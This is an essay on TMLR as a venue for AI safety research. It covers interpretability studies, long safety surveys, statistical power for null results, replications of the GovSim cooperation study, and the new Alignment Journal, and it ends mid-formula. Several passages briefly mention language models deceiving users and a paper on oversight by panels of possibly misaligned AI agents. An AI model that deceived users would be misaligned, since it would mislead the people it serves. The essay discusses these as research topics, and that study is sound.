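**Interpretability of neurons.** Many methods explain a neural network by describing what its individual neurons respond to. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues examine whether neurons are the right units to describe by comparing the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier, with principal components. These are patterns of activity across many neurons, and the first few are chosen to capture as much of the variation in the network's activity as possible.

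The researchers used two numerical measures of completeness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does. They also ran a user study to see which explanations people found easier to understand. The most important principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than the most important neurons. A relatively small number of components also explained much of the variation, so a person would have fewer things to examine.

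AlexNet is an old model, and the finding may not hold for newer ones. Dey and colleagues limit their recommendation to "networks like AlexNet", so they don't claim more than their evidence supports.

**Interpretability of concept-based models.** A concept bottleneck model makes predictions in two steps. To identify a bird, it might first predict whether the bird has a red wing and a curved beak, then use those results to predict the species. People can inspect the intermediate results, which are supposed to explain the final prediction. But the explanation is misleading if the model predicts a red wing based on the beak.

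In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues test for this problem by changing input features that should be irrelevant to a concept and checking whether the model's prediction of that concept changes. They developed three metrics, along with theoretical results, and found that many concept-based models used in practice fail the test. One reason is that the models can't always tell different concepts apart. The paper's main finding is that a popular kind of explanation is often unreliable, though it also suggests some ways to reduce the problem.

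TMLR listed the paper as a new submission on March 23, 2025, and as accepted 15 weeks later, on July 6. That is close to the journal's usual pace.

**Evaluation.** Vision-language models that answer questions about medical images may do worse on images from another hospital than on images like those they were trained on. In *SURE-VQA*, Kahl, Erkan and colleagues argue that existing tests of this problem are inadequate for three reasons. The tests often use artificial changes to the images, which may not predict how a model handles real changes. They score answers by matching words, so they can mark a correct answer wrong if it is phrased differently. They also often leave out simple baselines that would show whether the model is using the image.

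The researchers built a test that addresses these problems. It uses real differences within the data, and a language model judges the answers. They compared several methods of fine-tuning, or further training a model for a particular task, on three medical datasets with four types of change. No method was consistently the most robust. Baselines without access to the image did surprisingly well, presumably because some answers can be guessed from the question. A hospital that relied only on a model's score could therefore overestimate how well the model reads scans.

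### Why did these authors choose TMLR?

The counts can't show why authors sent their papers to TMLR. Dey and colleagues may have chosen it because they expected conference reviewers to dismiss a study of AlexNet, because they had missed a deadline, or because they liked the journal. A digest doesn't record whether conferences had rejected a paper before it went to TMLR.

Some conferences make rejected papers public, so a researcher could search their records for the titles of TMLR papers to get a minimum number of earlier rejections. This search would miss papers that changed titles and those rejected by venues that keep rejections private. Asking the authors would be more reliable and would also reveal their reasons.

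The counts also don't show whether TMLR is more or less likely to accept a safety paper than any other paper. Finding out would require acceptance rates by subject. The digests would help, because they list new submissions as well as accepted papers. For instance, the new submissions in the July 2025 digest include FORTRESS, which describes a filter meant to stop harmful prompts from reaching a language model. Someone could follow a few hundred of these submissions on OpenReview and compare the results by subject, though this would leave out desk rejections.

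### What share of safety papers appear in TMLR?

The share of safety papers that appear in TMLR is probably much smaller than the share of TMLR papers that are about safety. Nobody seems to have counted the first share, but the sizes of the main venues give a rough idea.

ICLR accepted 5,355 papers for its 2026 conference, nearly four times as many as TMLR published in 2025. If 11.4% of the papers at each venue were about safety, ICLR would have about 610 safety papers and TMLR about 163, or 21% of the combined total. If NeurIPS and ICML each had as many safety papers as ICLR, TMLR's share would fall to about 8%.

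The true figure could easily be lower. Many safety papers appear only as preprints, workshop papers or company reports. If half of all safety papers appeared at none of these four venues, TMLR's share would be about 4%. The conferences may also publish proportionally more research on frontier models than TMLR. If such research made up twice as large a share of their papers as of TMLR's, TMLR would publish about 4% of the frontier-safety papers at the four venues, before counting work that appears elsewhere.

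To measure TMLR's share of safety papers directly, a researcher would draw a random sample from a dated list of such papers, preferably one compiled without regard to venue, and look up where each was published. The result would depend heavily on the list. One focused on language models would leave out most of the TMLR papers in the main count, including the studies of AlexNet and medical images.

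The timing would matter too. Anyone who looked up Gema and colleagues' paper in the autumn of 2025, before TMLR published it, would have recorded it as a preprint with no venue. Waiting at least a year after the list's last entry would catch most such papers, but it would miss some because authors don't always update a preprint's page after publication. Searching TMLR's own records for each title would avoid that problem, unless the title had changed.

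## Does TMLR suit long safety papers?

TMLR has no maximum length and has published safety surveys and research agendas of about 100 pages. In 2024 the median wait for a decision on a long paper was 113 days, only 16 more than for a regular one. But reviewers are unlikely to check 100 pages as closely as 12. The main claims of such papers are also often about what matters or what nobody has solved, and such claims are hard to support with evidence.

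### The length rules

A regular submission has up to 12 pages of main content, not counting references and appendices. Authors can submit a longer paper if its content justifies the length, though TMLR warns that unusually long papers are likely to face delays. Reviewers get four weeks instead of two for papers over 12 pages, but the time limits for the discussion and the decision stay the same.

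Appendices go after the references, and reviewers choose whether to read them. The researcher with the deception test could therefore keep her main text to 12 pages, move her extra experiments to an appendix and qualify for the two-week deadline. But her reviewers might not read the appendix, so anything they need to judge her main claim, such as how the program classified replies, belongs in the main text.

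The big conferences are stricter about length. In 2025, NeurIPS allowed nine pages of main text at submission, ICML eight and ICLR ten. They also let authors attach appendices, but reviewers don't have to read them, so about 90 pages of a 100-page survey could go unreviewed.

JMLR accepts long papers but includes appendices in the page count. According to its *Information for Authors*, papers over 35 pages will take longer to review, and the journal may reject them if it can't find an editor and reviewers. The cover letter for a paper over 50 pages must justify the length, and the paper still risks a desk rejection.

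### Why long papers take only slightly longer

Reviewers get two extra weeks for long papers, which raises TMLR's target from about 63 days to 77. This accounts for almost all of the 16-day difference that Cho and colleagues reported between long and regular papers. In 2024, regular papers took 34 days longer than their target, and long papers 36 days longer than theirs.

However, any paper of 13 pages or more counts as long, and most long papers are probably much closer to 15 pages than to 100. The 113-day median is therefore a poor guide to how many days a very long paper will take.

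### Surveys and research agendas in TMLR

Many of TMLR's long safety papers both survey existing research and set out an agenda of problems for other people to work on.

An early example is *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023). Companies were already using this method to train their leading language models, but little public work had described its flaws systematically. The 32 authors reviewed more than 250 papers, separated problems that better techniques might solve from limits of the method itself, and proposed standards for auditing companies that use it. The preprint came out in July 2023, and TMLR published it that December.

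*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider area. It describes 18 challenges in three groups: understanding language models scientifically, developing and deploying them, and dealing with their effects on society. One challenge is that evaluations can mislead, for example because rewording a prompt changes a model's score or because the test questions were in its training data. The paper also poses more than 200 research questions, each meant to be about the size of a dissertation.

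*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) covers technical tools that could help people govern AI. It classifies problems by task, such as assessing a system or verifying a claim about it, and by whether the target is data, computing hardware, a model or a deployed system. One problem is how to verify where AI chips are located.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) review a single field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They divide reverse engineering a neural network into three steps: breaking it into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. They find unsolved problems at every step. Choosing the parts is hard, they argue, because networks don't divide naturally into neurons or layers. Researchers can also start from a human concept and look for it inside the network. The usual tool for this,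 a probe, can find a pattern that correlates with the concept but that the network doesn't use.

| | Authors | Length | Preprint | TMLR publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | 42 | about 100 pages before references | April 2024 | September 2024 |
| Reuel and colleagues | 33 | 99 pages in total | July 2024 | April 2025 |
| Sharkey and colleagues | 29 | about 36 pages before references | January 2025 | September 2025 |

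These papers appeared in TMLR five to nine months after their preprints. That gap includes the review, but it may also include time before submission and time spent preparing the final version.

TMLR announced a Survey Certification for Reuel and colleagues' paper on April 20, 2025. Earlier that month it gave one to a survey on the honesty of language models. Casper and colleagues presented their survey as a poster at ICLR 2025, nearly two years after the preprint.

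A research agenda can be much shorter than 100 pages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026), which TMLR published in March 2026, takes 32 pages to set out 16 problems with the safety of models whose trained parameters anyone can download.

### Large benchmarks

Benchmark papers can be long because their authors have to describe many tasks. TMLR published two of the best known in 2023. BIG-bench, which has more than 400 authors, collects 204 tasks for language models. HELM, which later received an Outstanding Certification, compared 30 models across 42 scenarios and measured qualities such as calibration, robustness and bias as well as accuracy.

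Reviewers can apply TMLR's question about evidence more easily to these papers than to a research agenda, because the papers' main claims are measurements. A reviewer can inspect a sample of the tasks, and other researchers can rerun them. But three reviewers can't examine 204 tasks in detail, so they may miss a badly designed one. One such task would barely affect the overall results but could mislead someone who used it alone.

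### What counts as evidence in a survey?

TMLR's scope includes surveys that "draw new connections, highlight trends, and suggest new problems". The TMLR FAQ lists similar aims but joins them with "and/or", which suggests that a survey could qualify by identifying open problems alone. The FAQ also tells authors to emphasize what their survey contributes, so a series of summaries with no wider point would probably not be enough.

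TMLR holds surveys to the same standard of evidence as other papers. Reviewers have to apply it to several kinds of claim, some of which are much easier to check than others.

Claims about published results are the easiest for reviewers to check. For example, Sharkey and colleagues write that a small model learned to do modular addition, the kind used on a clock face, with a mathematical technique called a Fourier transform. A reviewer who doubts this can read the study they cite.

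Showing that a problem is unsolved is harder, because no citation can prove that a solution doesn't exist. Authors can search carefully and explain their methods, as Reuel and colleagues do in an appendix. Reviewers and other readers can then name any solution the authors missed. When Casper and colleagues' survey appeared on LessWrong, under the title *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a reader sent a list of missing papers, including some of the reader's own, and the authors agreed to consider adding them. Reviewers also have a reason to recommend their own work, so a missing citation may not be a gap in the argument.

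Calling a limitation "fundamental" implies that no improvement within the method would remove it, which is a stronger claim than saying the problem is unsolved. A list of failed attempts can't establish the stronger claim, so the authors must explain why any such attempt would fail.

Claims about importance are the most difficult. Anwar and colleagues call a challenge foundational if assuring the safety of language models would be very difficult without overcoming it. Nobody can test this directly with an experiment, but reviewers can use the definition to dispute a claim. For example, a reviewer might argue that developers could assure safety by testing a model's behavior, without understanding its internal workings, so the lack of good interpretability tools is not a foundational challenge. The authors could reply by explaining which dangers testing would miss, or they could call the challenge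 important instead of foundational. They can add evidence or narrow the claim, just as they could for an experiment.

Anwar and colleagues also describe their paper as the most comprehensive and detailed treatment of its subject to date, and they support this by comparing it with five earlier overviews. Only one of those is exclusively about language models, and they consider it too narrow because it concentrates on developers accidentally giving a model the wrong objective. A reviewer could test the claim by looking for a broader overview missing from the comparison.

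Reuel and colleagues claim less. They call their catalog incomplete and don't assess whether solutions are feasible or whether particular governance proposals are desirable. They argue that progress on these problems would make AI governance more robust "on net", but they also warn that hardware for monitoring AI chips could be used to spy on people with legitimate purposes, and they don't try to measure whether the benefits outweigh such harms. A strict reviewer could fairly ask them to soften the "on net" claim.

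An agenda can therefore meet TMLR's criteria without proving that its priorities are right. Acceptance means the action editor found the agenda's account of the field accurate and its arguments convincing enough for its claims. A funder still has to decide separately which of 200 questions to fund.

Reuel and colleagues state that, except for the two lead authors, being an author of their paper doesn't imply endorsing all of it, so readers shouldn't assume that all 33 authors support every recommendation. TMLR's current policy requires every author to take full responsibility for all the content. The two positions are arguably compatible, since an author could answer for the paper's accuracy while disagreeing with some of its emphasis.

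### Can three reviewers check 100 pages?

A reviewer must read 25 pages a week to finish a 100-page agenda in four weeks, compared with six pages a week for a 12-page paper due in two. The agenda still counts as only one of a volunteer reviewer's six annual assignments, the same as an eight-page paper. Paying reviewers by the page would compensate for some of the extra work.

Reviewers probably read some parts of a very long paper closely and skim the rest. Anwar and colleagues expect other readers to do the same, and they include a guide suggesting where to start for those who can't read the whole paper.

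Breadth may be a bigger problem than length. Reuel and colleagues' paper covers cryptography, cybersecurity and hardware engineering as well as machine learning, and a machine learning researcher may not know whether tamper-resistant chips are an open problem. The paper includes a table that matches its sections to readers' backgrounds, which an action editor could use to choose reviewers with different expertise. TMLR requires at least three reviewers but sets no maximum, so the editor could recruit a few more and divide the sections among them. This would work well for agendas whose sections stand alone, as long as someone checked that the parts were consistent.

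Large groups of authors also make it harder to find qualified reviewers, because TMLR excludes people with conflicts of interest. These include an author's frequent collaborators, anyone who has worked with an author in the past three years, and people at institutions where an author has a conflict. Sharkey's coauthors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and more than a dozen other places. Many of the people best qualified to review their paper had probably helped write it or worked with someone who did.

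The many specialist coauthors can correct one another's sections before submission. But people who agree to write an agenda together are likely to share some assumptions about what matters, which an outsider would be more likely to question.

TMLR's submission quotas could also delay large collaborations. A paper with 42 authors would use only about 0.1 of each author's annual quota of 2, but a group of 42 is more likely than a group of four to include someone who has used up their quota. If so, the group would have to wait until the next year, because TMLR's authorship rules don't allow it to drop someone who qualifies as an author.

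Acceptance at TMLR is weaker evidence for a passing claim on page 80 of a survey than for the central claim of a short paper. Anyone who plans to rely on a passing claim should read the study behind it.

### Surveys of a fast-moving field

A survey of language models can be out of date by the time a journal publishes it. In a paper that TMLR published in September 2025, Sharkey and colleagues write that even state-of-the-art models that handle both text and images struggle with tasks a four-year-old could easily do. They cite a 2023 study, but models had changed a great deal since then, so it couldn't support a claim about the best models of 2025.

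Faster review wouldn't have solved this, because the study was already more than a year old when the preprint appeared. The authors could have written that models tested in 2023 struggled with these tasks, which would remain true even if later models improved. Reviewers of surveys should look for words such as "current" and "state-of-the-art" and check the dates of the studies cited.

Some parts of a survey last longer than others. If someone found a reliable way to verify a chip's location, one entry in Reuel and colleagues' catalog would become obsolete, but their way of classifying problems might still be useful.

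TMLR is a poor fit for a survey that its authors want to keep updating. Published papers are final apart from rare corrections, and the ban on reusing archival work rules out a second edition, even of a TMLR paper. The authors could post updates as preprints, write a new survey from scratch, or send an expanded version to JMLR, which requires a note justifying the length of any paper over 50 pages.

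The delay before TMLR publishes a survey does little harm to readers who have already seen the preprint. By then, the main benefits of publication are the corrections made during review and a citable version of record.

### Interactive papers

On November 25, 2025, TMLR announced Beyond PDF, a submission format based on web pages. Authors can include interactive figures and videos alongside text, equations and images.

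Interactive figures are particularly useful for interpretability research. One common way to work out what a part of a network does is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly. If a part responds to hundreds of sentences about dates, it may represent dates. A PDF has room for only a few examples from a few parts, and readers have to trust that the authors didn't choose only the clearest ones. In an interactive figure, readers could pick any of several thousand parts and look at the examples themselves.

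This would make selective reporting easier to catch, but it wouldn't prove that an explanation is correct. Knowing what activates a part of the network doesn't reveal how that part affects the output. To learn that, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching the part off and measuring what changes. They could make those results interactive too, so that readers could switch off a part of their choice and compare the model's answers.

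Some early interpretability work on visualizing what networks respond to appeared as interactive articles in Distill, a web journal that stopped publishing new papers in 2021. Beyond PDF again gives this kind of work a peer-reviewed venue, though interactive figures take time to build and give reviewers more to examine. Authors should put the evidence for their main claim in the text and static figures, in case a reviewer skips the interactive ones or they later stop working.

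## Does TMLR suit negative results and replications?

TMLR will publish a negative result if the authors support it with evidence and other researchers could learn from it. It regularly publishes replications, including at least 18 in 2025, ten of them on interpretability or how language-model agents behave. Papers that simply report that a safety method didn't work are harder to find, perhaps because authors seldom write them. TMLR can do little about that, since it reviews only finished studies.

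### How unpublished failures mislead readers

Suppose 20 teams independently test a training method that is meant to make language models misbehave less but does nothing. Each team tests for an improvement at the 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of finding one that isn't real. On average, one team will find an improvement by luck, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one team does and journals publish only positive findings, a practice known as publication bias, readers will see one paper reporting that the method works and none of the 19 failures.

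The lucky team's result will also make the method look powerful. Suppose each team collects 200 replies from a model trained with the method and 200 from a model trained without it, and both models misbehave 10% of the time. In a study of that size, a difference has to reach about five percentage points to be statistically significant. The one published paper would report that a useless method cut misbehavior roughly in half.

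A team whose experiment fails may, without any dishonesty, move on to something else because they expect reviewers to find the result dull. Under TMLR's criteria, reviewers can't reject a sound paper because it shows no improvement, but the journal does less to invite such papers. Alignment, the new alignment journal, explicitly calls for negative results, while TMLR's list of suitable papers mentions reproducibility studies but not negative results. The closest item is accounts of existing techniques that "shed light on the strengths and weaknesses of the methods".

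### What the authors of a failure have to show

A method that failed is the most familiar kind of negative result. Suppose a researcher trains a model with a penalty for lying, and the model lies as often as before. Reviewers will want to know whether she gave the penalty a fair trial. She could show that her code works on a simpler task where similar penalties are known to help, and that she tried a reasonable range of settings. She can't show that no version of the penalty would work, but she doesn't need to if she claims only that the versions she tried failed. Her paper should interest anyone planning to try the same thing.

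Some studies with negative results were looking for an effect rather than an improvement. For example, a researcher might expect larger models to deceive users more often but find no difference between large and small ones. She would mainly struggle to show that her study was big enough to detect a difference.

In a failed replication, a team repeats a published experiment and gets a different result. Suppose a second team reruns the deception test on the same two models and flags 70% of one model's deceptive replies, where the original researcher had flagged 92%. With 250 deceptive replies in each study, chance can't explain a gap that large. However, the developer may have updated the model since the first study, or the second team may have written its instructions differently. The team needs to rule out such explanations before it can blame the original study. Where possible, it should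 use the same model version, prompts and scoring program. The original code may also fail to run. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that the setup files for the experiment they were repeating didn't work. They told the original authors, who fixed the files.

A counterexample to a general claim can need the least data. If the researcher had kept her claim that the test detects deception in language models, a second team could refute it with one model on which the test clearly did no better than chance. The same finding wouldn't refute her narrower claim about two models from one developer, or a claim about what usually happens, such as that the test works on most models.

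Counterexamples can do very well at TMLR. Gema and colleagues' paper challenges the assumption that models always do better with more time to reason, and TMLR gave it a J2C Certification in December 2025 as well as the Featured Certification. Readers are more likely to be interested in a failure that contradicts their beliefs than in one they half expected.

### How large must a study be to find "no effect"?

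A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A finding of no effect is weak evidence against an effect if the power was low, because the study would probably have missed the effect even if it existed.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of its replies, and a researcher wants to be able to detect a method that reduces this to 5%. For the usual two-sided test, which also allows for the method making things worse, the number of replies she needs from each version of the model is roughly

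*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two misbehavior rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With rates of 0.10 and 0.05, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 replies from each version.

| Misbehavior without the method | Misbehavior with the method | Replies needed from each version |
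|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | about 135 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 10% | 8% | about 3,200 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |

Small improvements take far more data to detect than large ones. Rare kinds of misbehavior also take far more data than common ones, which matters because the most serious kinds are often rare. With 100 replies from each version, a researcher would have only a 27% chance of detecting a drop in the misbehavior rate from 10% to 5%.

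A confidence interval helps readers judge a null result. If each version misbehaved in 10% of 430 replies, the 95% interval for the difference would be about plus or minus four percentage points. The researcher could then report that she found no reduction and that a reduction of more than four points is unlikely given her data. With 100 replies from each version, the interval would be about plus or minus eight points, so the method might have eliminated most of the misbehavior without her noticing. Under TMLR's criteria, she could either collect more replies or drop the claim that the method doesn't work and report that her results were inconclusive.

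The formula assumes that the replies are independent. Asking ten questions 43 times each produces 430 replies, but these give less information than replies to 430 different questions would, since a model tends to answer the same question similarly each time. A reviewer should therefore check how many different situations a study covers as well as how many replies it includes.

### When is a replication more than a class exercise?

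TMLR illustrates its interest criterion by comparing two kinds of replication. Students who rerun a published paper's experiments for a machine learning class learn something, but reviewers could reject their report if it offers no insights that apply more widely. TMLR could accept a report that systematically studies how robust a published method is, or how well it generalizes, and draws practical lessons for readers.

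Suppose some students rerun the deception test on the original two models and flag 91% and 87% of the deceptive replies, almost the same as in the published paper. That result alone might only be enough for a class report. But if they also tried five other models, reworded the instructions and found that the test fails on replies shorter than a sentence, anyone who uses the test would want to know.

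The comparison does not rule out student work. The University of Amsterdam built its FACT AI course around reproducing published papers, and NeurIPS's organizers have praised the quality of the results. Curvo and colleagues were all students at that university when they wrote their replication.

A plain confirmation is harder to publish under this standard. If a safety test matters, it is useful to know that a second team repeated it unchanged and got the same result, but that team may have to add new models or settings to publish in TMLR. TMLR's editorial policies also rule out papers that only reimplement an idea somebody has already reproduced. In the example with 20 teams, the first team to publish a failure would have a good case for acceptance, but later ones might struggle, even though readers could learn the most by combining all 20 studies.

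TMLR's editors don't seem to apply this rule very strictly. ML Anthology's 2025 list includes two reproductions of GNNBoundary, a method for explaining networks that process graphs, and two of a paper on making explanations of image models more faithful. A second replication can evidently be accepted, presumably if it adds something new.

### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

Many replications reach TMLR through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which invites researchers to test published findings. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, Joelle Pineau started the challenge at ICLR in 2018 as a small community experiment, and participants in the early editions published their reports in ReScience, a journal for computational replications. The organizers came to believe that the best reports tested a paper's specific claims in new settings and explained where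 those claims held, rather than only labeling the paper reproducible or not.

TMLR announced its partnership with the challenge on October 18, 2023. Since then, the challenge has considered only replications that TMLR has already accepted. The organizers held their first in-person conference at Princeton in 2025.

For 2026, the challenge became an official track at NeurIPS, according to both the announcement and NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, which describes the arrangement as an experiment. The conference opens in Sydney on December 6, and authors present their replications there alongside papers from the other tracks. The replications remain TMLR publications and don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

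The organizers check that an accepted TMLR paper fits the track and decide whether its authors will give a talk or present a poster, but they don't review the science again. In the announcement, they say that negative results and partial failures to reproduce are as valuable as confirmations. Researchers with a failed replication therefore have a route to a major conference that doesn't depend on a J2C Certification, although they can't present the same paper in both tracks.

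To qualify for the 2026 track, authors had to submit their paper to TMLR after June 20, 2025 and have it accepted by September 30, 2026. It's unclear whether the paper also needed a Reproducibility Certification, because the NeurIPS call mentions one as part of the process but the NeurIPS announcement doesn't. If the track returns in 2027, authors should ask the organizers whether they need one.

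The call also limits the track to replications of papers published in 2025 or later. That keeps it focused on current work but excludes older findings that safety researchers still rely on, including the one the next three replications tested.

### Three replications of one study of AI cooperation

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tests whether language-model agents can share a limited resource without using it up. In the main scenario of its simulation, GovSim, five agents fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what the others caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses. The agents succeed if the fishery lasts 12 months.

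When the lake is full at 100 tons, the agents can safely take 50 tons between them, or 10 each, because the remaining 50 will double back to 100. If each takes 15, only 25 tons remain, which grow to 50. If each tries to take 15 again the next month, they will empty the lake, because 75 tons is more than it holds.

Later teams tested two claims by Piatti and colleagues. One was that only the largest models could sustain the fishery. The other was that agents cooperate better when they follow universalization, the principle of asking "What if everybody does this?" before acting. Piatti's team applied it by telling each agent that the fish stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount.

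Curvo and colleagues, who posted their replication as a preprint, repeated the fishing experiments with eight of the original models. They confirmed that large models such as GPT-4-turbo could cooperate with or without the principle, while smaller models failed without it. They also mixed a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, with a weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, in the same groups and found that strong agents could lead weak ones to cooperate more.

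Their replication also shows why statistical power matters. They had only about 70 hours of computing time and paid for access to commercial models themselves, so they ran each original setting three times. They considered this enough to check whether their results fell within the original margin of error, but acknowledged that it could be a limitation. A model that sustains the fishery half the time would succeed in all three runs one time in eight, so three runs can reveal a big difference between models but not a moderate one. They used five runs for their new experiments.

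van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also largely reproduced the original results, including the advantage of larger models. They also tested models trained to reason at length before answering, which did better than general-purpose models of similar size but used more compute. TMLR gave their paper a Reproducibility Certification in August 2025.

*Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026), also published in TMLR, is the biggest challenge to the original claims. Silverio et al. tested newer, smaller models with public parameters. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, sustained the fishery with about 14 billion parameters, which is a counterexample to the claim that only the largest models can do it. This model didn't exist when Piatti and colleagues ran their experiments, so the result doesn't show that they made a mistake. Silverio et al.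 attribute the change to better model design and training.

Silverio et al. also confirmed that the universalization prompt helps, but concluded that most of the benefit comes from the number in it. An agent that reads how much everyone can safely take no longer has to work that out. Across a wider range of prompts, those with explicit numbers consistently beat abstract ethical ones. Van Erven and colleagues similarly found that older models benefited a lot from explicit limits, but that newer models coped better when the limits were only implied.

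A developer who wants AI agents to cooperate, and who read only the original paper, might conclude that a moral principle makes agents behave well and rely on it where nobody can calculate a safe limit. The replications give that developer good reason to test the agents without that limit first. Neither Curvo and colleagues nor van Erven and colleagues overturned the claim about size in 2025, so a reader who stopped at the first successful replication would have missed this.

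*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* (Garcia et al., 2025), another TMLR replication, raised doubts about what a benchmark measures. In the benchmark, language-model agents with different interests negotiate a deal. A single agent did about as well as several agents talking to each other in many scenarios, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can negotiate.

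### Do authors hold back, or do reviewers reject?

Safety topics are common among TMLR's replications. At least 18 papers on ML Anthology's list for 2025 are described as reproductions in their titles. Seven of these are on interpretability and three on agents that cooperate or negotiate, so over half are on safety topics, compared with about a ninth of TMLR papers in general. The Amsterdam course may be one reason, since its name stands for fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency, and its students would naturally choose papers about explaining models.

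Certification counts are a less reliable guide. Cho and colleagues report 8 Reproducibility Certifications in 2023 and 22 in 2024, which is about 1.5% and 2.4% of the papers TMLR published in those years. But some certified papers, such as BrowserAgent, don't seem to be replications, and some replications have no certification. TMLR's record for Silverio and colleagues' paper, for example, doesn't list one.

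Titles that report a failed method or a missing effect are much rarer. One on the 2025 list is *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*, by Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff. Counting these titles underestimates the number of negative results, because authors often present them as part of a more positive paper. Raman and colleagues, for example, presented their negative finding about concept bottleneck models alongside new metrics and possible remedies.

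The shortage of negative results could arise because authors don't submit them or because reviewers reject them. The success of replications suggests that authors' incentives matter more. Replications go through the same review process as other negative results, but their authors can also hope for a special certification and a place at a conference. The increase in certifications fits this explanation. Sinha, Forde and colleagues, in *[CFP] Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge 2023 (MLRC 2023)*, planned to announce the first papers accepted under the TMLR partnership by the end of May 2024, and certifications nearly tripled that year, though TMLR also published many more papers. Reviewers may also find a replication easier to accept because the original paper has already shown that people care about the question.

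The extra work of publishing a negative result gives authors another reason to stop. A team that tries a safety method on 100 replies from each version of a model and sees no improvement will often drop it. To publish the result, the team would need about 330 more replies from each version, enough evidence that it had used the method properly, and several weeks to write everything up. For most teams, trying a different method makes more sense. TMLR plans to expect more ambitious projects from 2027, which could add to the problem if editors regard a careful null result as unambitious.

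TMLR's rejected papers stay public, so a researcher could test whether reviewers are also to blame by comparing the acceptance rate for submissions that report a failure with the 69% for all reviewed papers in 2024. A much lower rate would suggest bias, though the researcher would have to check whether the rejected papers had weaker evidence. The comparison would miss desk rejections and failures that nobody wrote up.

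### Accepting a study before its results exist

Pre-registration, the remedy that Albanie and colleagues' workshop promoted, deals with authors' incentives more directly. Reviewers assess a plan that sets out the question, method and sample size. If they approve it, the journal commits to publishing the results, whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow the plan. In the example with 20 teams, a journal that accepted all 20 plans would publish about one apparent success and 19 failures, and readers would see that the method probably doesn't work.

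This format also stops researchers from choosing what to report after seeing the data. Suppose a team tests whether a method reduces each of ten unrelated kinds of misbehavior, using a 5% significance level. Even if the method does nothing, the team has a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent improvement (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the plan names one main measure, reviewers can see when the paper emphasizes another. At TMLR, reviewers see only the finished paper and may never learn about the nine measures it left out.

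TMLR's review process starts with a full manuscript, so an action editor can't approve a study plan in advance. The NeurIPS reproducibility track doesn't approve plans either, since it considers only papers that TMLR has accepted.

Pre-registration works well for a replication or a test of whether a training method reduces deception, because researchers can specify the measurements in advance. It works badly for exploratory interpretability research, where researchers may not know what they are looking for until they find it. Reviewing the plan would also delay the study. If review took 97 days, TMLR's median for a regular paper, the developer might have replaced the model being studied before the work began.

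Authors who want some of the benefits can post a dated plan online before collecting data and include an anonymous copy with their TMLR submission. Reviewers could then check whether the main measure or the sample size had changed. But a posted plan doesn't commit TMLR to publishing the results, and its authors can still abandon the paper if the method fails.

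## When does another venue suit a safety paper better?

The Alignment Journal, which opened to all authors in October 2026, is a better venue than TMLR for a general theory of how AI systems behave. A main conference suits a short paper whose importance reviewers will quickly recognize. A preprint or forum post suits a finding that people need this week. TMLR is still the best choice for most evaluations, replications and long surveys.

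### Who runs the Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is an open-access, peer-reviewed journal about designing superintelligent AI aligned with human values. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run operations. Eight senior editors decide which papers to accept, and usually recruit an action editor to lead each review. The senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, and Vanessa Kosoy, who looks for mathematical guarantees that agents will be safe. The seven advisers, who normally stay out of decisions on papers, include Paul Christiano, the originator of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

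The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave extra money, and NTT Research gave in-kind support. The journal operates under Principles of Intelligence, the parent organization of a research fellowship, and expects to become an independent nonprofit.

In September 2026 the Alignment Journal's editors were inviting selected authors to submit, and they planned to open submissions to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues announced the opening in *The Alignment Journal* (2026) on October 22. That day the journal's homepage listed four papers under review and none published. Together, the four papers had three of the nine reviewers they needed.

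### What it accepts

The Alignment Journal is for claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Such a claim could be a theorem, a proof that something is impossible, a formal framework or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Authors can include experiments that test the claim.

*Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, one of the papers on the Alignment Journal's October list, is a good example. Suppose a person wants a panel of AI systems to approve another agent's actions, but can't be sure that any panel member shares her goals. Each member reports whether a proposal would benefit it more than a baseline policy would, and the agent may go ahead if no more than *k* members disapprove. The paper proves that this rule is safe for her exactly when, after the removal of any *k* members, her own gain from a proposal *x*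 can be written as

*u*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₘ*u*ₘ(*x*) + *r*(*x*)

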